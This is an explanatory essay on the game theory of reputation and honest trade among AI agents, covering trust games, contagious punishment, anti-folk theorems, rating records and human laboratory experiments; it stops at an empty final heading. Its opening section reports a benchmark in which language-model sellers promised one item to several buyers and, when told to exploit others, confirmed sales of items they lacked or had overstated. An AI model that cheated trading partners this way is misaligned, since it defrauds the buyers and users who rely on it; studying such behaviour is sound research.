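# Reputation and honest dealing among AI agents in finite markets

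## Why honest trade between agents is a problem

A language-model agent is a program that uses a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT or Claude, to choose its actions. Such agents can now hold and spend a small budget, and they buy some things from other agents. For example, an agent whose user wants the combined market value of two companies needs their closing prices and share counts. It finds a second agent that sells them for 10 cents, pays, and waits for the figures. *Agent Money Benchmark* (2026), which tests how well agents spend money, includes the same calculation as a task, but with simulated sellers.

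The buyer pays before the seller delivers. Before paying, the buyer can compare the quote with the listed price, check that the quote has not expired and look up its own past purchases. Once the seller has the money, it can send the right figures, stale figures or nothing. The buyer can compare what arrived with what it asked for only after delivery.

A human buyer could dispute the card payment or complain to the platform, but these remedies are weak for agents. Chargeback rules are designed for purchases at human speed, and Visa's *Agentic payments from the ground up* acknowledges that there is no settled way to reverse a bad payment once agents pay each other thousands of times an hour. The sums are also too small to be worth disputing. Grigera Naón (2026), in *AI agents are on a shopping spree*, reports a count by the analytics firm Chainalysis in which more than 87% of payments on one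 widely used agent-payment system were below 10 cents. Escrow, where a third party holds the money until delivery, is available on the same network, but it is used mainly for larger purchases (about $35 on average at the biggest processor, going by the totals in Bitquery's *The x402 protocol moved $2.6 billion last month* (2026)), and somebody still has to judge whether the goods were as promised. Buyers therefore depend largely on the seller's own interest in future sales.

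Agent-to-agent trade in late 2026 is real but very small, and its exact size is hard to establish. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), 69 Anthropic employees let agents running the company's Claude model trade their belongings for a week, each with $100 to spend. The agents haggled in plain language and closed 186 deals worth just over $4,000, with no human sign-off. The employees then handed over the goods in person, so the experiment is good evidence that agents can strike deals, but it did not test whether they keep them. Larger figures come from x402, a protocol that attaches a payment to a web request and records it on a public ledger. Hodge (2026), in *Who's Actually Paying?*, counted 198.9 million x402 payments worth about $52.7 million on three blockchains since May 2025. Screening out self-payments, bulk flows and sellers with very few buyers left $25.6 million. Hodge judged that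 0.6% to 7.5% of this looked like the work of agents, or roughly $150,000 to $1.9 million. Ling, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?*, studied one of those blockchains, Base, up to June 2026. About 85% of its 136.7 million payments circulated within a single wallet or a cluster of linked wallets, and they could only estimate independent trade at between $187,861 and $20.3 million. Neither count shows whether the sellers were also agents.

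There is already some evidence that AI agents cheat when they trade. In *BazaarBench*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) simulated seven days of a second-hand market with 100 agents, 20 of them controlled by the model being tested. Under ordinary instructions, all five tested models tried to promise the same item to more than one buyer. Some of that may be bad bookkeeping, since the platform does not reserve an item when a seller accepts an offer. Telling the tested agents to exploit other traders had a clearer effect. Under ordinary instructions, both sides confirmed 15.4% of the tested sellers' agreed sales as complete even though the item was unavailable or its condition overstated. Under instructions to exploit, that share rose to 33.4%. Average weekly earnings rose from $20 to $33 per agent, mostly through sales of items the sellers never had. Cheating was profitable even though the market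 had ratings and public profiles, but a week gives a bad reputation little time to reduce a seller's earnings.

### The single sale

For example, the company figures might cost the seller 6 cents to obtain, be worth 15 cents to the buyer, and sell for 10 cents. An honest sale then earns the seller 4 cents and the buyer 5. A seller that takes the money and sends nothing earns 10 cents, which is 6 cents more than from an honest sale, and the buyer loses 10. Without a sale, both earn nothing. Game theorists call this a trust game, in which one party takes a risk first and the other then honours or exploits that trust.

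| Trust game | Seller delivers | Seller cheats |
|---|---|---|
| Buyer pays | buyer 5, seller 4 | buyer −10, seller 10 |
| Buyer does not pay | buyer 0, seller 0 | buyer 0, seller 0 |

The seller chooses after it has been paid, and it earns 10 cents by cheating but only 4 by dealing honestly. A buyer that can work this out keeps its 10 cents, and the two of them forgo a joint gain of 9. That outcome is a Nash equilibrium, meaning a set of strategies in which no player could earn more by changing only its own strategy. The single sale has no equilibrium in which trade occurs, because if there is any chance that the buyer will pay, the seller's best plan is to cheat, and the buyer's best response is not to pay.

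In a trust game, only one side can cheat. If both sides can cheat and each must choose without knowing the other's choice, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose two agents agree to swap data sets, with no money involved. Each set costs 6 to produce and is worth 15 to the agent that receives it.

| Prisoner's dilemma | Second agent delivers | Second agent withholds |
|---|---|---|
| First agent delivers | 9, 9 | −6, 15 |
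| First agent withholds | 15, −6 | 0, 0 |

The first number in each cell is the first agent's payoff. Withholding earns an agent 6 more whether the other delivers (15 instead of 9) or withholds (0 instead of −6). So both withhold, and this is the only Nash equilibrium. The two games also differ in how a trader can punish a cheat. A wary buyer can decline to pay, which nobody would mistake for fraud. In the swap, an agent has to withhold to punish its partner, and to an onlooker that looks exactly like cheating.

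### One buyer who comes back

When the same buyer can return, another opportunity to trade follows each sale with probability δ (delta), the continuation probability. The buyer pays as long as the seller has always delivered. If the seller cheats even once, the buyer never pays again.

A seller that always delivers earns 4 now, another 4 with probability δ, another 4 with probability δ², and so on. Call the expected total V. Everything after the first sale is the same stream over again, reached with probability δ, so V = 4 + δV, which gives V = 4/(1 − δ). A seller that cheats straight away earns 10 and then nothing. Honesty pays at least as well when

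4/(1 − δ) ≥ 10, so 1 − δ ≤ 0.4, so δ ≥ 0.6.

The seller cheats when δ is 0.5, because the honest stream is worth only 8, and delivers when δ is 0.9, because the stream is then worth 40. Postponing the cheat changes nothing, because a seller that reaches the fifth sale with a clean record faces the same comparison as at the first. The expected number of sales is 1/(1 − δ), so at the threshold of δ = 0.6 an honest seller expects two and a half sales worth 4 each, for a total of 10, which equals the payoff from cheating.

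The threshold of 0.6 depends on these payoffs. It equals one minus the ratio of the honest gain to the gain from cheating, so if cheating earned 40 and an honest sale still earned 4, the threshold would be 0.9. A seller that has made a thousand honest ten-cent sales may still cheat on one large order.

The calculation also assumes that the buyer notices every cheat. In *Agent Money Benchmark* the agents decide which checks to run, and a buyer that skips them may not see that its figures are a month old. If the buyer detects only half of all cheats, the seller compares 4/(1 − δ) from honest dealing with 10/(1 − δ/2) from cheating, and the threshold for δ rises to 0.75.

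The buyer's threat to stay away is believable because after being cheated once, it expects to be cheated again, and staying away is then its best reply. But trade can still fail, even with δ at 0.99, because if the buyer never pays and the seller would always cheat, neither gains by changing course alone. Repeated dealing makes honesty possible but doesn't guarantee it, and only experiments can show which outcome a given set of agents will settle into.

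Bitquery has rough evidence from Base on how long real sellers can expect to last. Of the 79,301 sellers that took between one and nine payments in July 2026, 4.6% took any in August, compared with 96.8% of the 95 sellers that took a thousand or more. These monthly survival rates cannot be used as δ in the formula, because δ is the chance of another sale to the same buyer. Still, the first group is far larger, so most sellers seem to be close to the single-sale case.

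A known last round is worse for honest trade than a short future. Suppose both agents know there will be exactly ten sales, perhaps because the buyer's user has funded ten purchases and said so. In the tenth sale the seller has nothing further to lose, so it would cheat and take 10 instead of 4. The buyer foresees this and does not pay. Since the tenth sale is lost whatever the seller does, honesty in the ninth earns no reward. The seller would cheat there too, so the buyer does not pay for the ninth either. The same reasoning rules out every earlier sale, back to the first. Reasoning backward from the end like this is called backward induction. It does not apply when δ is a probability below one, because neither agent knows in advance which round will be the last.

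Backward induction works only if each player knows when the sales end and is sure that the other reasons in the same way. If the buyer thinks there is at least a two-in-three chance that the seller will deliver regardless of profit, paying is worthwhile even in the tenth sale (a two-thirds chance of gaining 5 balances a one-third chance of losing 10), so the backward induction never starts. Language models trained to be helpful may well be sellers of this kind some of the time.

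### Three questions about a market

With many traders, whether honesty pays depends on who sees the record of past conduct, who meets whom, and what a cheat loses.

A buyer that avoids a seller after being cheated practises direct reciprocity, which means treating a partner according to how that partner treated it before. In indirect reciprocity, a trader responds to how the partner treated others. For example, a second buyer that has never dealt with the seller refuses to pay because the seller cheated the first buyer. To do this, the second buyer needs a reputation record, which is information about a trader's past conduct that later partners can see.

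If every buyer reads the record and shuns any seller that has cheated, a seller that never meets the same buyer twice has the same incentive to be honest as one with a single returning buyer. The threshold for δ is again 0.6, but δ is now the chance of another sale to any buyer. If only a share s of buyers check the record, a seller that cheats every time still earns 10 from each later buyer that doesn't check, so its expected total is 10 + 10(1 − s)δ/(1 − δ). An honest seller expects 4/(1 − δ), which is at least as much only if sδ ≥ 0.6. Even a seller almost certain of further sales therefore stays honest only if at least about six buyers in ten check. Checking takes effort, which is wasted if the seller is honest, so each buyer would prefer to leave it to the others.

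The contents of a trader's record matter as much as who reads it. A first-order record shows only what the trader did, such as withholding its data set in one swap out of twenty. A higher-order record also shows who its partners were and what they had done before, such as that the agent it withheld from had cheated three others. Only the higher-order record makes it possible to distinguish punishing a cheat from cheating, but it is longer, harder to verify, and more work to interpret.

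Matching is the rule that decides which traders deal with each other. In fixed pairs, the same two traders meet every time. Bitquery found something close to this on Base, where one wallet sent 13.2 million payments to a single address in 52 days, although the ledger does not show whether one operator owns both. In random pairs, partners are assigned at random, as when a dispatching program gives each job to a random idle agent. Traders can also choose their partners, as the agents in Project Deal did when they answered one another's listings.

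Fixed pairs offer the most opportunity for direct reciprocity because the same buyer and seller keep meeting. In random pairs, a cheated buyer may wait a long time to meet the seller again, depending on the number of traders. When traders can choose their partners, a buyer can leave a cheat at once, but the cheat can also look for buyers that have not heard about the cheating.

A seller that cheats a returning buyer loses later sales worth 4δ/(1 − δ). At the threshold this loss is 6, exactly the extra profit from cheating. A deposit can also make cheating costly. If the seller has staked 6 and is sure to forfeit it when it cheats, cheating earns 10 − 6 = 4, the same as honesty, even in a single sale. But a seller can escape the loss of later sales through an identity reset, in which it drops its spoiled name and returns under a new one without its record. If buyers trust newcomers as readily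 as established sellers and a new name is free, the seller has no reason to fear its record, however many buyers read it.

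## Random matching in a finite market: the theory

A seller of company figures with one returning buyer stays honest once δ reaches 0.6. Now suppose M buyers want figures, and in every round a dispatching program sends the seller one at random. An honest sale still earns 4 cents and cheating still earns 10. The market keeps no reputation record and the buyers do not talk to each other, so only the cheated buyer knows what happened. That buyer never pays this seller again, while the others keep buying as before.

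Cheating one buyer earns the seller 6 cents more today. The seller pays for this only in later rounds when the program happens to send the same buyer, which is one round in M on average. The expected number of later rounds is δ + δ² + δ³ and so on, or δ/(1 − δ), and each lost sale costs 4. Honesty therefore pays when

(4/M) × δ/(1 − δ) ≥ 6, so δ/(1 − δ) ≥ 1.5M.

In other words, the seller must expect to meet the same buyer at least 1.5 more times, which takes 1.5M more rounds when there are M buyers. With one buyer, the threshold for δ is the familiar 0.6. With ten buyers, the seller must expect 15 more rounds, so δ must be at least 0.9375. With a hundred, it must expect 150, so δ must be at least about 0.993. The small sellers on the Base blockchain, which took fewer than ten payments in July 2026, would need well over a year at that pace to make 150 more sales.

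### A record that only some buyers see

With a shared record, whether honesty pays no longer depends on the number of buyers, M. If each arriving buyer sees the seller's record with probability p and refuses to pay a known cheat, p has the same effect as the share of buyers that check, so honesty pays when δp ≥ 0.6. If p is 0.8, a δ of 0.75 is enough. If p is 0.5, cheating earns more however patient the seller is, because a seller that always cheats still collects 10 cents from about half the buyers, an average of 5 a round, while an honest one earns 4.

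The formula assumes that buyers rely on the record alone. If victims also remember who cheated them, a seller that cheats everyone eventually runs out of buyers, and a very patient seller would prefer honesty even at p = 0.5. How patient it must be depends again on the size of the market. With a hundred buyers, δ would have to be about 0.98.

### Punishment that spreads

The buyers discussed so far can recognise the seller. *Social Norms and Community Enforcement* (Kandori, 1992) gives an example in which a community cooperates although its members know only what they have experienced themselves. *Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Anonymous Random Matching* (Ellison, 1994) covers the case where traders cannot recognise their partners. Both papers rely on contagious punishment, in which anyone who has been cheated starts to cheat others.

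The rule is easiest to follow in the data swap. Two traders earn 9 each if both deliver and nothing if neither does. If only one delivers, that trader loses 6 and the other earns 15. Under the rule, each trader delivers until a partner withholds, and from then on withholds from everyone.

Suppose that, in a market of four traders, A withholds from B in the first round while C and D swap honestly. A and B will now both withhold. With probability 1/3, they meet again in the second round and the breach doesn't spread. With probability 2/3, one of them meets C and the other meets D, and nobody delivers from the third round on. On average, the breach takes 1.5 more rounds to reach everyone.

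For A, the breach brings 15 instead of 9 in the first round, another 15 when it meets C or D, and nothing after that. A prefers to deliver if

9/(1 − δ) ≥ 15 + 10δ/(1 − δ/3),

which is true from δ = 0.6 upwards. A has no record to protect and B cannot recognise it, but its own cheating comes back to it through C and D.

In a market of a hundred traders, the number of withholders nearly doubles each round at first, because almost every withholder meets someone who still delivers. If each round adds the average number of new victims, there are 2 withholders after the first round, then about 4, 8, 15, 28, 49, 74 and 93. After the ninth round, hardly anyone delivers. The table compares the δ that deters the first breach under this rule with the δ needed if traders recognise each other and a victim retaliates only against the trader that cheated it.

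| Traders | Victim retaliates against the cheat only | Contagious punishment |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 4 | 0.67 | 0.6 |
| 100 | 0.985 | about 0.86 |
| 10,000 | 0.99985 | about 0.93 |

Going from a hundred traders to ten thousand adds only six or seven rounds to the time contagion takes to spread. *Cooperation in Large Societies*, Wolitzky's (2022) survey of this literature, gives the general condition. With N traders, contagion deters cheating if (1 − δ) × log N is small, whereas separate retaliation by each victim needs (1 − δ) × N to be small, which is far more demanding.

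### Will the victim pass it on?

The table shows only that A would rather not start cheating. The threat works only if B, which has just lost its data, then starts cheating traders that did nothing wrong. Withholding from its next partner saves B 6 as usual, but it also speeds up a collapse that will end B's own trade.

Suppose B stalls, delivering once more before it starts withholding. In a market of a hundred, this delays the collapse by roughly 0.4 of a round. A withholder earns close to 15 a round while most others still deliver, so the delay is worth about 6.2 to a trader that hardly discounts the future, slightly more than the 6 it gives up by delivering. B would therefore rather stall if δ is above about 0.995. With data sets that cost 3 to produce and are worth 12, stalling would cost 3 and gain about 5. So the most patient traders, which have the most to lose from a collapse, are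 the least willing to carry out the punishment.

Nash equilibrium does not rule out such empty threats, because nobody has to carry them out as long as everyone follows the plan. Ellison therefore used a stricter standard, sequential equilibrium, which requires each trader's plan to be its best choice even after something unexpected happens, given reasonable beliefs about how it happened.

Ellison solved this with public randomisation, a random signal that all traders see. The signal has a fixed chance of coming up each round, and when it does, everyone goes back to delivering, whatever has happened to them. This softens the punishment, and the chance can be set so that A only just prefers not to cheat. B is then willing to withhold because, as Wolitzky explains, withholding becomes more attractive once others have begun to do it. In the market of a hundred with δ at 0.999, the chance of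 a restart would be about 0.14, or one round in seven. A punishment then continues into the next round with probability 0.86, which is the threshold in the table, and stalling is worth about 3 to B instead of 6.

Without a common signal, traders can get the same effect by counting rounds. They treat rounds 1, 151, 301 and so on as one market, rounds 2, 152, 302 and so on as another, and let a breach in one market affect only later rounds of that market. At δ = 0.999, waiting 150 rounds discounts the future by the same factor of 0.86. This works in theory, but it requires every trader to agree on the current round number and on an elaborate schedule.

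The restarts also limit the harm from mistakes. Under the original rule, a single accidental delivery failure eventually ruins the market for good. Ellison showed that the modified rule survives small amounts of noise and stays nearly efficient, but the noise must be smaller in a larger market. If one delivery in ten thousand fails by accident, a market of a hundred has a failure about once every hundred rounds, while a market of ten thousand has about one every round.

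Contagion is harder to sustain when a buyer pays first, as with the company figures. A buyer cheated by one of a hundred sellers has reason to think the other 99 are still honest. Paying the next seller gains 5 with probability 0.99 and loses 10 with probability 0.01, an expected gain of 4.85. Refusing gains nothing, whereas withholding in the data swap yielded 6 immediately. The buyer therefore keeps buying, and the punishment does not spread. Wolitzky describes a solution by Deb and González-Díaz, in which cheating during a long opening phase has no consequences until the phase ends. A buyer that sees a cheat later can then believe that the cheating began long ago and that many others are about to stop trading too.

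Deb (2020), in *Cooperation and Community Responsibility*, found another way for traders in anonymous markets to cooperate, provided they are patient enough. Traders announce a name before each deal, although nobody can verify it, and a victim punishes the cheat's whole community.

The most general positive result applies to anonymous traders. In *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Anonymous Random Matching*, Deb, Sugaya and Wolitzky (2020) proved that patient enough players can sustain almost any outcome that leaves each player better off than the worst the others could force on that player. Results of this kind are called folk theorems. This one holds without records, messages or a common random signal, even if some pairs meet more often than others.

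The proof works without collective punishment. Suppose the plan calls for one particular trader to withhold for a long block of rounds while everyone else delivers. If a second trader also withholds, the others can detect the difference statistically from their own deals. So even anonymous traders can reward or punish particular individuals, if they are patient enough to wait for the evidence.

### A few traders that always cheat

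All these results assume that every trader is rational and knows that the others are. Ellison warned that a single "crazy" trader that always withheld would defeat contagious punishment. Sugaya and Wolitzky (2020), in *A Few Bad Apples Spoil the Barrel*, proved a much stronger result, which economists call an anti-folk theorem. In their model, the market is anonymous and each trader has a small independent chance of being a bad type that always withholds. As the number of traders grows, the average payoff falls toward what traders would earn if everyone withheld, whatever strategies the rational traders use and however patient they are.

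Suppose a market has 10,000 traders, each with a 5% chance of being bad. The expected number of bad traders is 500, with a standard deviation of about 22. A rational trader that withholds in every round makes a market with 500 bad traders look exactly like one with 501. To deter it, the other traders would have to deliver noticeably less with 501 withholders than with 500, less again with 502, and so on through all the likely numbers. There isn't enough cooperation to take away at each step. Rational traders must therefore do almost as well as bad ones. Because a trader always gains more from a single deal by withholding than by delivering, this is possible only if rational traders almost never deliver.

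An earlier version, *Do a Few Bad Apples Spoil the Barrel?* (Sugaya and Wolitzky, 2020), contains a bound that is easy to calculate. For the data swap, a rational trader's average payoff per round is at most 22.5 times the probability of the most likely number of bad traders. If each trader has a 5% chance of being bad, that payoff is at most about 4.1 in a market of 100 traders, 1.3 in a market of 1,000 and 0.4 in a market of 10,000, compared with 9 if everyone delivered. A 5% chance does not look high for AI agents, given that all five models tested in *BazaarBench* tried to promise one item to several buyers under ordinary instructions.

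Uncertainty about the number of bad traders does more damage than the number itself. If everyone knew that exactly 500 of the 10,000 traders were bad, the argument would not apply, because a 501st trader who withheld would prove that a rational trader had deviated.

This theorem and the folk theorem of Deb and colleagues are both correct, but they rest on different assumptions. Deb and colleagues fix the number of traders, assume that all are rational, and ask whether enough patience makes cooperation possible. Sugaya and Wolitzky fix the chance that a trader is bad and let the market grow. Deb and colleagues' result applies to a market of four with no bad types, while Sugaya and Wolitzky's applies to an anonymous market of ten thousand with a few traders who always cheat. Sugaya and Wolitzky's assumptions seem much closer to real markets, so I would not count on contagion among anonymous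 agents.

One response is to trade in smaller groups, which are less likely to contain a bad trader but offer fewer opportunities. Under contagious punishment, one bad trader ruins a group, and Sugaya and Wolitzky calculate that the best group size is around one divided by the chance that a trader is bad. If that chance is 5%, the best size is about 20, and only a little over a third of such groups would contain no bad trader.

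Another response is to make identities visible, so that a victim can retaliate against the cheat alone and bad traders elsewhere do not matter. This works only if the same pairs meet often. With 10,000 traders and a δ of 0.99, a trader expects 99 more rounds and has about a 1% chance of meeting a given partner again. Sugaya and Wolitzky (2020), in *Communication and Community Enforcement*, showed that when traders deal often but rarely with the same partner, a small chance of bad types rules out cooperation even if everyone remembers who they dealt with. Each round, a trader learns only whether its current partner delivered, so it would need thousands of rounds to learn about thousands of others.

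Traders can solve this problem by talking to each other. In the simplest scheme, they keep a blacklist of those they believe have cheated a rational trader, compare lists with each partner before dealing, and withhold cooperation from anyone listed. News of every cheat then spreads as fast as contagion does, and cooperation again needs only (1 − δ) × log N to be small. Unlike contagion, this scheme punishes only the cheat and doesn't disrupt everyone else's trade.

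The scheme depends on honest reports, and whether traders have reason to give them depends on the kind of deal. Ali and Miller (2021), in *Communication and Cooperation in Markets*, found that if both sides can gain from cheating, as in the data swap, traders will report cheats truthfully only when the volume of trade is low. If only one side can gain from cheating, as when a buyer pays first, the need for truthful reports doesn't limit the volume. Paying first exposes the buyer to fraud but makes the buyer's reports more credible.

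### What the record has to contain

Platforms usually rely on a record instead of gossip. In *Record-Keeping and Cooperation in Large Societies*, Clark, Fudenberg and Wolitzky (2021) asked how much that record has to contain. They modelled an infinitely large population in which traders come and go, meet at random and see only each other's records. Personal experience is useless there because a trader will almost never meet anyone connected to its past deals. A finite market behaves the same way once it is large enough, which Wolitzky puts at around e^(1/(1 − δ)) traders, or roughly 22,000 when δ is 0.9.

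A first-order record shows only what a trader did, so withholding damages it by the same amount whether the partner was honest or a known cheat. The penalty is the loss of future earnings that results from this damage. Traders will deliver to honest partners only if the penalty is larger than what they gain by withholding from someone who delivers. They will withhold from cheats only if it is smaller than what they save by withholding from someone who withholds. In the data swap both amounts are 6, so no penalty meets both conditions.

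A small change in the payoffs can determine whether cooperation is possible. If a trader lost 8 instead of 6 by delivering to a cheat, perhaps because a rival would then hold both data sets, any penalty between 6 and 8 would work. If instead the gain from cheating an honest partner rose to 8, no penalty would work. Clark and colleagues proved that in this second case universal withholding is the only strict equilibrium, meaning one in which every trader does strictly worse by deviating. In the first case cooperation is possible, but when records contain occasional errors the payoffs must meet further conditions. Under some payoffs, traders with certain records must deliver to everybody, including cheats, because otherwise too many traders would end up in permanently bad standing.

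A second-order record, the simplest kind of higher-order record, also shows what the partner did in each deal, which removes the difficulty for any payoffs of the prisoner's dilemma. Under Wolitzky's rule, a trader is in good standing if all its past swaps ended with both sides delivering or both withholding. Two traders in good standing deliver to each other, and in any other pairing both withhold. A trader that withholds from a cheat keeps its good standing because the cheat also withholds, but one that cheats an honest partner loses it. The rule is harsh because the honest partner in that swap also loses its good standing. Clark and colleagues use versions that let traders regain good standing, and these still work when errors are rare and traders stay in the market for a long time.

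A market where buyers pay first can work with simpler records. A buyer who declines to buy from an honest seller only loses its own gain of 5, so the record does not have to separate justified refusals from unjustified ones. Clark and colleagues call such a refusal an unprofitable punishment and show that where one exists, first-order records can be enough. They class eBay's and Amazon's ratings as first-order and Airbnb's as second-order, since Airbnb's users can look up what their partner's earlier partners did.

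Giving lenders more detail about a borrower's record can reduce lending. Wolitzky describes a model by Bhaskar and Thomas in which lenders see a borrower's last few loans in full, say ten. If the borrower's only default was ten loans ago, that default will drop off the record after the next loan. The borrower then has reason to repay the next loan to keep its record clean, so lenders have no reason to refuse it, and the record in effect covers only nine loans. The same argument then applies to a default nine loans ago, and so on, until no default is punished and lending breaks down. Lending recovers if lenders learn only whether the borrower defaulted on any of the last ten loans, because they can no longer tell an old default from a recent one.

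*Observations on Cooperation* (Heller and Mohlin, 2017) also studies an infinite population. A small fraction of traders follow fixed strategies regardless of profit, and each trader sees a small random sample of its partner's past actions. If a trader gains more by cheating an honest partner than it saves by withholding from a cheat, nobody cooperates in equilibrium. If it gains less, and traders see at least two past actions, full cooperation is possible. Traders then deliver to a partner with no cheating in the sample and withhold from one with two or more cases. After a single case, they withhold just often enough to make cheating unprofitable.

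Here the bad apples are harmless and can even help, because a past cheat in the sample is evidence that the partner will cheat again. Nobody in the anonymous market could see such evidence. Heller and Mohlin also use their result to explain why people in laboratory experiments do not seem to follow contagious strategies.

Heller and Mohlin then let traders see what both sides did in each sampled deal. Cooperation now requires that the gain from cheating be less than half the victim's loss. The data swap meets this condition, since the cheat gains 6 and the victim loses 15, but it would fail if the cheat gained 8. In Clark and colleagues' model, second-order records work for any payoffs. The results differ because traders use the information differently. In Clark and colleagues' model, a fixed rule turns a trader's whole history into a standing, and everyone acts on that standing, whereas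 Heller and Mohlin's traders see a few raw cases and have to guess what kind of partner produced them.

The best sample in the model shows traders only how a partner treated those who delivered. Cooperation is then possible in every prisoner's dilemma, because withholding from a cheat never appears on a trader's record and so nobody hesitates to do it.

### One bit, read once

*Honesty, Stigma, and Cooperation in an Overlapping-Generations Game* (Li and Lukyanov, 2025) models an even smaller record, a single mark called a stigma. Each agent makes two deals, one when young with an old partner and one when old with a young partner. An agent that cheats a cooperating partner receives the mark, which only its next partner sees. Some agents are honest by nature and cooperate with anyone unmarked. The rest are strategic and differ in how much they would lose by cooperating with a partner that cheats.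 Strategic agents always cheat when old because they have no later deals, so the mark can influence them only when they are young.

In this model, mutual cooperation has a payoff of 1. Suppose cheating a cooperator has a payoff of 3 and 60% of agents are honest. Li and Lukyanov's formulas then give two stable outcomes: either all strategic young agents cooperate with unmarked partners, or none do. If agents expect more than about 24% of strategic young agents to cooperate, cooperation grows until all of them do, and if they expect fewer, it dies out. With 65% honest agents, this threshold falls to about 6%, so having more honest agents makes the cooperative outcome easier to reach but doesn't guarantee it.

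An unmarked record is also evidence of honesty, but how strong that evidence is depends on how strategic agents behave when young. If none of them cooperate, 79% of unmarked old agents are honest. If they all cooperate, nobody gets a mark, and an unmarked agent is no more likely to be honest than the average agent, at 60%. But a strategic agent that judged each action by its worst possible result would never cooperate, since its current partner might be a cheat.

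Such a limited record must also last. If some marks disappear before the next deal, cheating becomes more attractive, and unmarked agents include more former cheats. With 60% honest agents and a cheating payoff of 3, full cooperation is no longer an equilibrium once more than one mark in nine disappears. An agent that can take a new name could erase all its marks.

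## Human trust experiments with strangers, partners and ratings

Most games in the theory of random matching have several equilibria, including one in which nobody ever deals honestly. To find out which outcome people reach, economists have set up small markets in laboratories and paid the participants, mostly students, according to how they played.

### Strangers without records

*Cooperative Behavior and the Frequency of Social Interaction* (Duffy and Ochs, 2008) is the most direct test of contagious punishment. Students played a prisoner's dilemma in which each earned 20 cents if both cooperated and 10 if both defected. If only one defected, that player earned 30 and the other nothing. After each round, the game continued with probability 0.9. In some sessions, students kept the same anonymous partner until the game ended. In others, a computer drew a new partner every round from the 6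 or 14 people in the session and showed nothing about that partner's past. A session lasted about 100 rounds, divided into roughly ten games.

Whether students played with a fixed partner or with strangers made little difference at first. In the opening round of the 14-person sessions, 48% of students cooperated in fixed pairs and 43% in random pairs. Over the second half of those sessions, the rates were 63% in fixed pairs and 4.5% in random pairs. Duffy and Ochs also switched the matching partway through some sessions. Students who had learned to cooperate with a fixed partner stopped almost at once when they began to meet strangers, and students who had stopped cooperating with strangers started to cooperate once they had a fixed partner. Because the same students behaved in both ways, the matching must have caused the difference.

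Camera and Casari (2009), in *Cooperation Among Strangers Under the Shadow of the Future*, gave strangers better conditions for cooperation. They paired players at random within anonymous groups of four, and the game continued after each round with probability 0.95. Mutual cooperation paid each player 25 and mutual defection paid 10, while a lone defector earned 30 and left the other player with 5. Cheating a cooperator therefore raised a player's payoff only from 25 to 30, compared with from 20 to 30 in Duffy and Ochs's game. Camera and Casari later added four sessions with groups of 14, which played a single game each.

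The table compares the δ in each experiment with the minimum δ needed to deter a first defection. For random pairs, this minimum assumes that everyone follows contagious punishment, as in the data swap.

| Experiment | Matching | δ used | δ needed | Cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera and Casari | Random pairs among 4 | 0.95 | 0.44 | 60% |
| Duffy and Ochs | Fixed pairs | 0.90 | 0.50 | 55% |
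| Camera and Casari | Random pairs among 14 | 0.95 | 0.65 | 24% |
| Duffy and Ochs | Random pairs among 6 | 0.90 | 0.74 | 15% |
| Duffy and Ochs | Random pairs among 14 | 0.90 | 0.82 | 8% |

In every row δ is above the threshold, so full cooperation was possible if everyone had expected it, but the cooperation rates fall from 60% in the first row to 8% in the last. The margin between the δ used and the δ needed shrinks in the same order, from 0.51 to 0.08. Five cases from two laboratories can't establish a rule, but they suggest that a market designer should want δ well above the threshold.

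Camera and Casari's comparison of two group sizes gives the clearest evidence on how the number of traders affects cooperation, because the payoffs and δ were the same in both. The cooperation rate was 60% in groups of four and 24% in groups of fourteen. The groups of four had more practice because they played five games instead of one, but they already cooperated 55% of the time in their first two games. Duffy and Ochs found no statistically significant difference between groups of 6 and 14, perhaps because so few people cooperated in either.

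### Why strangers stop cooperating

In three further sessions of 14 students each, Duffy and Ochs asked every student how many of the other 13 would have to cooperate in a single round before they would do so themselves. Of the 42 students, 14 said they would never cooperate, and the rest needed about eight others to cooperate, on average. When the same students then played the repeated game with random partners, those who had given a number cooperated 6.5% of the time and the others 1.4%. Most students were therefore willing to cooperate if enough others did, but few others did. The third who said they would never cooperate were close to the "bad types" in Sugaya and Wolitzky's theorem, in which even a 5% chance that a trader is bad is enough to ruin a large anonymous market.

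A few students kept trying to cooperate. Cooperation jumped in the first round of each new game and then fell again, and the jumps shrank as the session went on. Every screen showed the random number that determined whether the game continued, so the students had the kind of common signal that Ellison's restarts require, but they did not manage to restart cooperation with it.

The students may also have failed to work out how quickly a defection would come back to them. Duffy and Xie (2016), in *Group size and cooperation among strangers*, tested this in communities of 12 members with a continuation probability of 0.75. In the main sessions, each community had one person, who knew that the other eleven members were robots programmed to carry out contagious punishment.

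Duffy and Xie kept the community at 12 members and varied how many played together in each round, so their experiment does not test the size of the market. In every version, a player earned 1 if everyone in the group cooperated, and a lone defector earned a bonus on top of that. In groups of six, a defection spreads to five others at once, and cooperation is worthwhile as long as the bonus is at most 0.65. In pairs, it spreads to only one other, and the limit is 0.40. With a bonus of 0.5, people cooperated 80% of the time in groups of six and 36% in pairs. When Duffy and Xie cut the bonus in pairs to 0.3, cooperation rose to 69%.

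These participants responded to the speed of contagion much as the theory assumes. But when Duffy and Xie put more people into the groups of six, without changing the payoffs, cooperation fell from 80% with one person and eleven robots to 42% with two people and ten robots, and to between 6% and 10% with six people and six robots. People could evaluate the threat well enough when they knew that the others would carry it out, but they could not rely on one another.

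Cooperation also varied widely among the two-person communities. In the last three games, three of the nine pairs always cooperated, three never did, and the other three fell in between. All nine pairs had the same payoffs and instructions, so an observer could not have predicted from the rules of the market which pairs would cooperate.

A more recent experiment by Martínez-Martínez and Normann (2025) supports this explanation. They varied the number of players in a single repeated dilemma and adjusted the payoffs so that the δ required for cooperation stayed the same. Cooperation still fell as the number of players rose, which they attribute to greater uncertainty about what the others will do. Larger playing groups had the opposite effect in Duffy and Xie's communities of robots, because there was no such uncertainty and only the faster contagion mattered.

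People also do not punish defection the way contagion requires. In Camera and Casari's anonymous groups of four, a player who had met a defector became 43 to 55 percentage points less likely to cooperate, and the effect persisted. But about 40% of individual actions did not fit the contagious rule. In *Cooperative strategies in anonymous economies*, Camera, Casari and Bigoni (2012) examined players individually and found a wide mix of strategies, in which persistent defectors did not drive out persistent cooperators. Under strict contagion, one defector would soon have ended all cooperation in a group of four. Players' departures from the rule weakened the threat against cheats, but probably also kept some groups cooperating.

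### What a record adds

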